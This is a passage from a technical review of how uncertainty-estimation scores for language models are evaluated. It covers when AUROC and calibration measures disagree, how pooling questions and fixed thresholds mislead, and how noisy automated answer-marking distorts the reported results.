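|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | 0.844 | 1 | 0.062 | 1 | 0 |
| Sequence probability | 0.836 | 2 | 0.122 | 4 | 4 |
| Similarity of five answers, separate requests | 0.758 | 3 | 0.149 | 6 | 9 |
| Stated confidence, five separate requests | 0.746 | 4 | 0.113 | 2 | 4 |
| Similarity of five answers, one request | 0.739 | 5 | 0.186 | 7 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, five answers in one request | 0.722 | 6 | 0.118 | 3 | 9 |
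| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.573 | 7 | 0.124 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 34. With n = 7 methods, the correlation is

1 − 6 × 34 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 204/336 = 0.39

This correlation is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings of seven methods would have one at least as far from zero about 40% of the time. The correlation is −0.05 for the yes/no questions, 0.62 for trivia and 0.90 for maths, though the yes/no and maths figures are based on only five methods each. SQuAD is the only one of the four sets on which the same method came first on both measures.

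For the 16 scores in Ou and colleagues' trivia test without reasoning, the correlation between ECE and AUROC is −0.28, or −0.12 if we leave out Ecc, whose sign is suspicious. Knowing a score's ECE in that test would have been almost no help in predicting its AUROC.

The measures agree much better in other results. Voss tested all five of his methods on TableBench with three models, and AUROC and ECE had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. Three of the methods check whether a model gives the same answer when it is asked repeatedly or given the table in a different file format. These three beat stated confidence and P(True) on both measures for all three models. The models answered only 27% to 43% of the questions correctly, so methods that lowered confidence in doubtful answers both improved the ranking and reduced overconfidence.

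Ou and colleagues also found clear winners when the two Llama models reasoned before answering trivia questions. For both models, EigV and Deg tied for first out of 21 scores on AUROC, ECE, Brier score and AURC.

In earlier work on images, AUROC and ECE sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't. In 2022, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker simulated two models with the same AUROC but different ECEs. A year later, Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that a group of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did better than the rest on both measures. Even two abstention measures can disagree, as AURC and AUGRC did in Traub and colleagues' comparison.

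## When does AUROC itself mislead?

AUROC measures only ranking, so it misleads when people use it to judge something else, such as which of two models is safer to use or which of several answers to the same question is correct.

### Different models make different errors

AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score detects its own model's errors. If two models make different errors, the detection problems also differ, and Ashukha and colleagues conclude that the resulting AUROCs "cannot be directly compared".

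The ten answers show how such a comparison can go wrong. Suppose a new version of the model gets answers 9 and 10 right, with uncertainty scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and nothing else changes. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the AUROC falls from 0.833 to 0.688 (11 of 16 pairs) because the two errors that were easiest to detect are gone. The new version is still preferable, since its selective risk is lower at five of the ten coverages and the same at the others.

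AUROC can also rise when a model gets worse. If answer 8 were wrong instead of right and kept its score of 2.5, accuracy would fall to 50% and AUROC would rise to 0.92.

Suppose model A has an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.80, while model B has an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.85. Model B has the better AUROC but a far worse AUGRC, 0.077 against 0.011. Even if model B withheld a fifth of its answers and all of them were wrong, 12.5% of its remaining answers would still be wrong, compared with 5% for model A when it answers everything.

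Galil and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to Ashukha and colleagues. They used AUROC to compare 484 ImageNet classifiers because they think it can "normalize" differences in accuracy that distort other measures. Across all the classifiers, they found almost no correlation between AUROC and accuracy, so AUROC wasn't simply measuring accuracy. But within single families of models they found strong correlations, some positive and some negative, so accuracy may still affect a particular comparison.

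Comparing AUROC across models is still informative. If one model's uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.85 and another's has 0.80, the first score better separates its own model's right and wrong answers. This doesn't show that the first model is safer, or that its method of computing uncertainty is better. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC addresses the safety question. To compare two methods of computing uncertainty, researchers can apply both to the same answers from the same model, so that both have to detect the same errors.

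Ashukha and colleagues make an exception for out-of-domain detection, where the score is used to separate familiar images from images of a different kind. Which images are unfamiliar doesn't depend on the model, so every model is tested on the same problem.

### Task performance and meta-d′

Psychologists use the type-2 ROC curve to measure how well people judge their own answers. It plots the share of right answers given with confidence above each level against the share of wrong answers given with confidence above that level. The area under this curve is the AUROC used here, and psychologists found that it also depends on how good people are at the task itself.

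Signal detection theory, a standard model of perception, explains why. Suppose someone has to say which of two stimuli appeared. Each stimulus produces an internal signal that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′. Researchers estimate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

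The hit rate is how often the person says "B" when B appeared, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "B" when A appeared. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations. An ideal observer picks the stimulus whose curve is closer to the signal, and is more confident the further the signal is from the midpoint between the curves. The table shows how this observer would do if both stimuli were equally common.

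| d′ | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their signals perfectly when judging their confidence. Their AUROCs differ only because the stimuli are easier to tell apart in some rows than in others.

The usual correction is meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the person uses all the available information. For example, someone with a d′ of 2 and a type-2 AUROC of 0.66 has a meta-d′ of about 1, so their M-ratio is about 0.5.

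*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC and d′ varied together across tasks, while the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Someone who looked only at AUROC might have concluded that these two models were better at judging their own answers on some tasks than on others.

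The correction mattered much less when Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, where AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed. They did find a case where the two measures ranked two results in opposite orders, but those results came from different models on different tasks. Mistral on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative sentence task. They acknowledge that recent work has challenged the M-ratio's independence from task performance.

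Meta-d′ doesn't suit open-ended questions, because a model naming the author of a novel isn't choosing between two stimuli and so has no d′ in the required sense. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli, but Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps the M-ratio near 1 for any model. Cacioli used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper, then replaced it with normalised metacognitive information. On trivia questions, the new measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

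Whether to correct AUROC for task performance depends on the purpose of the measurement. A researcher who wants to know how much of its available information a model uses needs a measure like the M-ratio. A user who wants to catch errors should look at the uncorrected AUROC along with accuracy, because a score that detects errors well is equally useful to them whether the reason is good self-knowledge or an easy task.

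### Pooling easy and hard questions

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not distinguish between answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of the questions in a test are easy for a model, which gets them right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with only 5% right. The model's confidence is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one.

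AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either when it is computed over all the answers together. A random right answer comes from an easy question 95% of the time, and a random wrong answer comes from a hard one 95% of the time. The score ranks a pair correctly when the right answer comes from an easy question and the wrong answer from a hard one, and it ties when both questions are easy or both are hard. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.95² + ½ × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95, even though the AUROC among answers to a single question is 0.5.

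Larger test sets don't help. If a test has 500 questions and the same number of answers to each, at most one in 500 right-wrong pairs comes from a single question. The pooled AUROC would hardly change even if the score ranked all of those pairs wrongly.

Pooling sets of questions can also hide a good AUROC. Suppose uncertainty is 0.1 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones in one set, and 0.3 for right answers and 0.4 for wrong ones in another set where all answers are longer. The AUROC is 1 in each set, but it is 0.75 when the sets are combined, if all four kinds of answer are equally common.

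How much of a typical AUROC comes from recognizing difficult questions varies a lot. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) tested four scores based on token probabilities, using five reasoning models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Every score better predicted which questions a model tended to get right than which of its answers to the same question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

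Other scores depend less on question difficulty. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a system that reads a question and an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.742 for pooled answers and 0.726 within questions, on 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. The small gap shows that the system judges the answers themselves. But leaving out questions that every model got right or every model got wrong removes much of the variation in difficulty, so the gap could be wider on a full test set.

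In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a new method beat stated confidence by 0.08 in AUROC, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. The lead fell to 0.05 among attempts at questions of the same estimated difficulty, so roughly a third of the apparent improvement came from recognizing hard questions. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74 with difficulty held constant, so it wasn't just a measure of difficulty.

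*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that long solutions, unstable answers and differences in meaning between answers were more closely related to a question's difficulty than token-level uncertainty was. This suggests that scores based on these features need the most careful checking.

Recognizing difficult questions is useful in itself. A help desk, for example, needs to know which customers' questions the model is likely to get wrong so that it can pass them to a person. Pooled AUROC is the right measure for that task, but not for choosing between several answers to the same question.

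### Choosing between answers to the same question

Self-consistency is a common way to improve a language model's answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the most frequent answer is chosen. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave more weight to answers with higher confidence, which can save a lot of computation. For example, with two possible answers and a model that gives the right one 60% of the time, an unweighted vote needs 40 attempts to be right 90% of the time. If right answers count twice as much as wrong ones, fewer than ten attempts are enough.

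They tested four kinds of confidence with nine models on four sets of maths and reasoning questions. They proposed within-question discrimination to predict which kind would help most. This is the share of right-wrong pairs from the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The table shows the averages. The first column of figures gives the saving in answers from using a weighted vote over ten answers instead of an equally accurate unweighted vote. ECE and Brier score were computed after temperature scaling.

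| Confidence | Answers saved | Within-question discrimination | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Probability of the response | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |

The method with the best ECE helped least, while within-question discrimination ranked all four methods correctly by savings. This perfect match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only four methods and two of them were a single point apart in savings. The table also does not include pooled AUROC, so the experiment is direct evidence only against ECE and the Brier score. The case against pooled AUROC rests on the example with easy and hard questions.

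Taubenfeld and colleagues probably counted ties as half when they computed within-question discrimination, as AUROC does, although their published formula gives ties no credit. Without that half credit, a score with only two values could hardly reach 52.2% unless it separated right from wrong answers better than P(True) does. Its small savings make that unlikely.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, also judge scores within questions. They compute an AUROC for each question that has at least one right and one wrong answer, then average over the questions. To score an answer themselves, they cut off the model's reasoning three quarters of the way through and let the model finish it again. If the same answer comes back, they give it more weight. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66% of its right answers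 and 22% of its wrong ones.

This score had the best within-question AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting weighted by this score matched the best accuracy of unweighted voting while using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Better ranking may not explain all of this reduction, since the regenerated answers also count in the vote and can include a right answer that the first attempts missed.

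Some of the older scores did worse than chance. Self-certainty, a score based on token probabilities, had within-question AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.41 for Ministral3-14B on the four benchmarks. Weighting this model's answers by self-certainty would tend to favour the wrong ones.

A score-weighted vote can choose the wrong answer even when the within-question AUROC is perfect. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth gives the right answer and scores 2. The AUROC is perfect because the right answer scores highest, but the wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2. If the right answer scored 5, it would win by 5 to 4, and the AUROC would be the same.

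Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's certainty early in a response is a better indicator of the question's difficulty, while its certainty near the end is a better indicator of whether that response is right. They used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate and late certainty to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an unweighted vote over 256 responses, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. The two kinds of AUROC can therefore guide different decisions in one system.

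### A good ranking and a bad threshold

Suppose every right answer has a confidence of 0.0009 and every wrong one has 0.0001. The AUROC is 1, but a system that releases only answers with confidence above 0.5 would release nothing.

Real scores can also rank answers well while being poorly calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven scores on maths problems with nine language models. The probability of the whole response had the second-best AUROC, 0.790, but its ECE was 0.500. The test was balanced so that half of the answers were right, which means that a confidence of 0 for every answer would also give an ECE of 0.500.

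A recalibration map can fix the scale, or a developer can choose a much lower threshold. Both rely on the relationship between scores and errors staying the same, which it may not do when the score is the probability of the whole response. Li and colleagues found that this score ranked answers well partly because wrong answers tended to be longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities. When right and wrong answers were similar in length, most of its advantage over other scores disappeared.

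In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured how well thresholds carry over to new data. For each of 19 scores, they used 500 labelled answers to choose thresholds that should catch a given share of errors, from none to all. They then recorded the share of errors each threshold caught among 1,000 trivia answers and averaged the distance from the target. A threshold that flagged every answer, whatever the target, would be off by 0.5 on average. The table shows the results for five of the scores on Llama 3 8B.

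| Score | Threshold from trivia questions | From search-engine questions | From grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS (token probabilities weighted by importance) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE (the model's internal activations) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

The AUROC on the trivia answers is the same across each row because moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking. P(True) and semantic entropy are equally reliable with a threshold from trivia questions but differ greatly with one from maths, and AUROC can't show this difference. Stated confidence misses its targets even on familiar questions, probably because models state so few distinct values that no threshold catches exactly the intended share.

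Thresholds sometimes fail completely. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts answers only if it can certify a low error rate. With a threshold set on Natural Questions, a collection of open-ended questions, the procedure accepted no answers on TriviaQA, another such collection. Adding labelled examples from TriviaQA didn't help, so the requirement to certify a low error rate may have contributed as much to the failure as the change of questions.

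But thresholds can carry over reasonably well. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and tested them on another. The results were worse than on the original benchmark, but the error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets.

The remedy is to choose the threshold using labelled answers from the setting where the system will run, and to check it again when the questions change. Bakman and colleagues also recommend that papers proposing a new score report how far its thresholds miss their targets on a different dataset.

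### Thresholds nobody would use

AUROC averages the share of errors caught over every possible rate of false alarms, from flagging none of the right answers to flagging all of them. Most of that range is irrelevant to many users. If a company can review 200 of 10,000 answers and 1% of the answers are wrong, it can flag at most about 2% of the right ones, but the other 98% of the range still counts towards the AUROC.

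Two scores with the same AUROC can therefore differ in the part of the ranking that matters. The table compares the original order of the ten answers with the one from the discussion of abstention curves that has an early error, in position 3, and the other errors in positions 8, 9 and 10.

| | Original order | One early error |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Errors caught with no right answers flagged | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
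| Right answers flagged in order to catch every error | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

A reviewer with very little time should prefer the order with one early error, but someone who has to catch every error should prefer the original order.

A partial AUROC uses only the part of the curve where the share of right answers flagged is at most f, the highest acceptable share. It is the area under that part divided by f, which equals the average share of errors caught within that range. With f = 1/6, it is 0.50 for the original order and 0.75 for the other. A random score would average f/2, or 0.083, so 0.50 is much better than chance here.

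Another option is to compare scores at a single operating point. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) sets each threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the correct predictions, then measures what share of the incorrect predictions it also accepts. The paper tested image classifiers on which the competing scores had similar AUROCs. Its own score was best by this measure in 11 of 20 experiments.

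A fixed point makes small differences easier to see but is also noisier. If a test set contains 50 errors and the system accepts 30% of them, that figure has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. As with a fixed coverage, researchers should choose the point before they see the results.

The same operating point can mean different risks for different models. Suppose two systems each accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is 1.6% if the underlying model is right 95% of the time, but 17% if it is right 60% of the time. Selective risk takes accuracy into account, so it is the better measure for a user with a limit on accepted errors.

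Sometimes the threshold isn't known in advance. Galil and colleagues point out that requirements may change, or that one model may have to serve users with different needs. An average over the whole range of thresholds is then a reasonable summary. They suggest averaging selective risk over only the likely coverages if those are known.

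## What happens when the correctness labels are wrong?

Every measure described so far compares a score with correctness labels, so mistakes in the labels affect the results. Suppose answer 4 in the running example was right, but the marker rejected it because it was a full sentence instead of a name. With that label corrected, the score ranks 20 of 21 pairs correctly, and its AUROC rises from 0.833 to 0.952.

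### Marking free-text answers

Question sets usually come with reference answers, and a marker decides whether the model's answer matches the reference. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and recorded the markers used in each. Some papers used more than one, and Ilia and Aziz couldn't tell what seven of the papers used.

| Marker | How it decides | Papers |
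|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | A model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and replies yes or no | 26 |
| Word overlap | The answer shares enough words with the reference | 19 |
| Exact or near-exact match | The answer is the same string as the reference, or almost | 14 |
| Semantic similarity | A network turns both texts into vectors, which must be close enough | 11 |
| People | Annotators compare the answer with the reference | 6 |

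Of the 61 papers that didn't rely on human marking alone, only 14 checked their marker against people.

Labeling answers by word overlap requires a threshold, and the choice matters a lot. ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It combines precision (the sequence's share of the answer) and recall (its share of the reference) into an F1 score. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. This correct answer fails at a threshold of 0.3, while the single word "Paris" would score 1. Overlap can also pass wrong answers. If the reference were "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Lyon" would score 0.83.

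In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which was told to reply in a complete sentence. The table shows how well other markers agreed with these people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Marker | Kappa with the four people |
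|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Language model as judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| AlignScore, a small model trained to compare texts | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.86 |

Several published evaluations use a threshold of 0.5, which was useless here. Recall works better because extra words don't lower it, but an answer that lists several candidates also passes if one of them is right.

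Software can also introduce errors. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that widely used code for two other overlap measures returns zero if either text is too short, which means fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 and fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in the question sets they examined have only one or two words, so an answer identical to the reference can still get zero.

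### Random mistakes

The simplest case is a marker whose mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Let a be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, b the share of answers marked right that are really wrong, and A the true AUROC. If we draw one answer marked wrong and one marked right, each mark may be correct or mistaken, which gives four possibilities.

| Answer marked wrong is really | Answer marked right is really | Probability | Chance that the answer marked wrong has higher uncertainty |
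|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| right | right | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| right | wrong | ab | 1 − A |

In the middle rows, both answers are of the same kind, so either is equally likely to have the higher score. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2

This equation is a shorter form of one that Santilli and colleagues derive. It means that random mistakes in the labels shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5 to 1 − a − b times its original size.

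Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for a marker that flips each label with probability p:

measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × A + p

This is the special case where a = b = p, which holds when half of the answers are actually correct. If wrong answers are rarer, the same flip rate distorts the measured AUROC more. The next table assumes a true AUROC of 0.8 and a 10% chance of flipping each label.

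| Answers really wrong | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the marker wrongly fails 9.5% of all answers and correctly fails only 4.5%, so most of the "errors" the score should detect are right answers. The measured AUROC depends on how common errors are, even though the true AUROC doesn't. An accurate model can therefore seem to have a worse uncertainty score than an inaccurate one just because the marker makes mistakes.

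When several scores are compared on the same answers, random label mistakes don't change which one is expected to have the highest AUROC, as long as a + b is below 1. They do bias the measured AUROC towards 0.5, as Santilli and colleagues' own equation shows, so their phrase "noisy but unbiased" is accurate only for the order of the scores. The differences between scores also shrink. In the last row, a true gap of 0.05 would be measured as only 0.016, which takes far more data to detect.

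The other measures suffer too. With 10% of labels flipped:

- A system that is wrong on 2% of its accepted answers appears to be wrong on 11.6% of them.
- A perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9 appears to be right only 82% of the time, for an ECE of 0.08.
- A model that always reports 0.99 and is right 99% of the time has a measured NLL of 0.51 instead of 0.056.

### Mistakes related to the score

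If the marker's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score, they can make a worthless score look good. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Length then carries no information about correctness, so its AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. Suppose also that the marker fails every long answer that is right. All the answers it passes are then short, and two thirds of those it fails are long. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC of length is 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.83.

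Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real evaluations. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, changing only the marker. Longer answers had lower probabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.9. ROUGE-L F1 also gives longer answers lower scores, with correlations between −0.5 and −0.7 depending on the threshold. An uncertainty score based on the probability of the whole answer is therefore rated higher for predicting which answers ROUGE-L will mark wrong, whether or not they are wrong. The language-model judge's marks had a correlation of about 0 with length.

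One test used answer length alone as an uncertainty score. It was competitive when answers were labelled correct or incorrect by word overlap or semantic similarity, but came last when a language model judged them.

Answer length can still be a real sign of uncertainty, though. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results over several language-model judges, length was still among the best three of 14 methods in 31% of their question-answering tests. Some models may write more when they don't know the answer.

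*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) makes a similar comparison, marking the answers of two models first with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and then with GPT-4o-mini as judge. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure. The usual calculation divides by the starting figure and gives 31%. Perplexity's apparent advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) shrank by about three quarters.

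The best of the six methods also changed, from effective rank with ROUGE-L (0.925), which is based on the model's internal activations, to semantic entropy with the judge (0.729). But ROUGE-L doesn't raise every method's score. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, semantic entropy scored higher with the judge (0.832) than with ROUGE-L (0.769).

In the same paper, three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judge labelled wrong. These figures probably exaggerate how often ROUGE-L and the judge err in general, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed.

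### Choosing a marker to suit a method

Since the marker affects the ranking, a researcher can choose one that favours a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help by counting how often each method finished in the top three, first with the average over several judges and then with the most favourable marker.

| Method | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable marker |
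|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

A team can make the same selection without cheating, by trying a few thresholds and keeping the one where its results "make sense".

### Poor judges and good scores

Ilia and Aziz also tested how automated markers affect the AUROCs of good and bad uncertainty scores. They had people mark answers from four models on three sets of 100 questions, giving 12 combinations of model and question set. For each combination, they ranked seven scores by AUROC using the human labels, then recalculated the AUROCs using labels from automated markers. They called a marker good if its F1 against the human labels was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3. The figures below are averages of their published results over the 12 combinations.

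| Labels from | Best score's AUROC | Worst score's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Good markers | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Bad markers | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When bad markers label the answers, the uncertainty scores that are really the worst look better on average than the best ones. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions. With human labels, the entropy of its sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.67, the lowest of any score. With bad markers, its AUROC rose to 0.96 and it usually ranked first.

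Some of the loss for the best scores is expected, because random labelling mistakes pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and a score that starts further away loses more. The best score also ranked first under human labels on only 100 answers, so its AUROC was probably a little high by chance and would tend to fall under any other set of labels. Neither effect can raise the worst score's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.70, which requires labelling mistakes that are related to the scores.

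A marker's agreement with people is only a rough guide to how much its mistakes distort the evaluation. Ilia and Aziz found that even among markers with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9, some preserved the human ranking of the uncertainty scores much better than others. The effect also depends on which answers are marked incorrectly. Wrongly failing confident answers makes a good uncertainty score look worse than it is, and wrongly failing doubtful ones makes it look better.

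### Cacioli's correction

Bad labels produced a false result in an earlier version of Cacioli's study of how much four models' confidence reveals about the correctness of their answers. That version reported a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and normalised metacognitive information on trivia questions, so the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence appeared.

The marker accepted an answer if it exactly matched one of the reference's accepted forms or was at least 85% similar to one. It usually rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence. Cacioli compared the labels with 1,200 human judgements and found that the marker had rejected 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's, because some models wrote much longer answers than others.

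The new marker also accepts an answer that contains an accepted form as consecutive words. This raised agreement with people from 0.76 to 0.86 but introduced 1.4% false positives. The table shows how the trivia results changed.

| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Information, old labels | Information, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.427 | 0.560 | 0.328 | 0.206 |
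| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.543 | 0.584 | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Most of the change comes from Mistral, whose accuracy rose by 13 points while its informativeness ranking fell from first to third. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on trivia questions and was 0.00 on Natural Questions. Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse relationship and attributed much of that pattern to a grader that penalized the wordiest model.

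The old marker probably inflated Mistral's informativeness because Mistral was less confident per token in its longer answers, so its confidence predicted which answers the marker would fail. If so, averaging the log-probability over tokens, as this study did, doesn't protect a score from length bias in the labels.

The original result was also weak evidence because it compared only four models. Even with no relationship, a perfectly reversed order would appear by chance 1 time in 24.

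Other findings survived. On trivia questions, confidence was still about twice as informative for the best model as for the worst, and Gemma still came last. (The corrected paper also describes Gemma as last on Natural Questions, but its own figures put Mistral last there, at 0.085 against 0.108.) The link with abstention became stronger. The models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from withholding their least confident half of answers, and the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.80 to 1.00. (The corrected paper still names Mistral as the model that benefits most from abstention, which this correlation rules out.)

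The new labels also contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers the new marker rejected were right, and this rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. Cacioli therefore warns against relying on small differences in the models' ranking.

### Getting better labels

One remedy is to use tasks where a program can check the answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that every uncertainty method should pass tests on code and maths before anyone applies it to open-ended text. A program can run code against its tests, and it can check a maths answer that is a single number. The evaluation still has to use such a check. Taparia and colleagues instead marked maths answers by word overlap, which may be why their AUROCs fell below 0.5.

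An uncertainty method that does well on such tasks may not do well on others. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the best method differed between code, text written to strict constraints, and ordinary questions. I would treat a method's failure on code as a warning, but its success as only weak evidence that it would work on, say, medical advice.

For open-ended answers, the most useful step is to have people mark a sample. Ilia and Aziz found that 100 answers were enough to separate good markers from bad ones in their tests. They recommend calculating each uncertainty score's AUROC on this sample once with the human labels and once with the automated ones, because a marker's overall agreement with people doesn't show which scores its labels favour. A sample of 100 can reveal a large distortion but can't reliably rank scores with similar AUROCs. If 30 of the 100 answers are wrong, an AUROC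 of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05.

The sample also provides estimates of a and b, which can be used to undo the effect of random mistakes:

A = ½ + (measured AUROC − ½) / (1 − a − b)

For example, if the measured AUROC is 0.72, a is 0.20 and b is 0.05, the corrected value is 0.79. The correction works only if the marker's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. This can be checked by comparing the uncertainty of right answers the marker passed with the uncertainty of right answers it failed, and doing the same for wrong answers. If the marker tends to fail uncertain answers, the correction will overstate the AUROC.

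Using several judges helps with a different problem, which is that a language model may change its verdict when someone rewords the prompt or asks again. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate the AUROC separately for each judge and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many of the differences that papers report between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

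Averaging AUROCs across judges doesn't remove the pull towards 0.5, however, because label errors affect every judge's result. Taking a majority vote on each label can reduce it. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 10% of answers, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a true AUROC of 0.8 would then be measured as 0.78, instead of 0.74 with a single judge. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the gain will be smaller, and it makes sense to mix model families. It also makes sense to avoid using the same model both to judge the answers and to compute the uncertainty score, because Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the score's results.

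Adding more judges cannot correct a wrong reference answer, and people who follow the reference will repeat its mistakes. But disagreement between judges can help find questions with wrong reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 trivia questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious problems with most of the reference answers. One question asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and the only accepted answer was "(Wild) at", which was missing the "c" in "cat".
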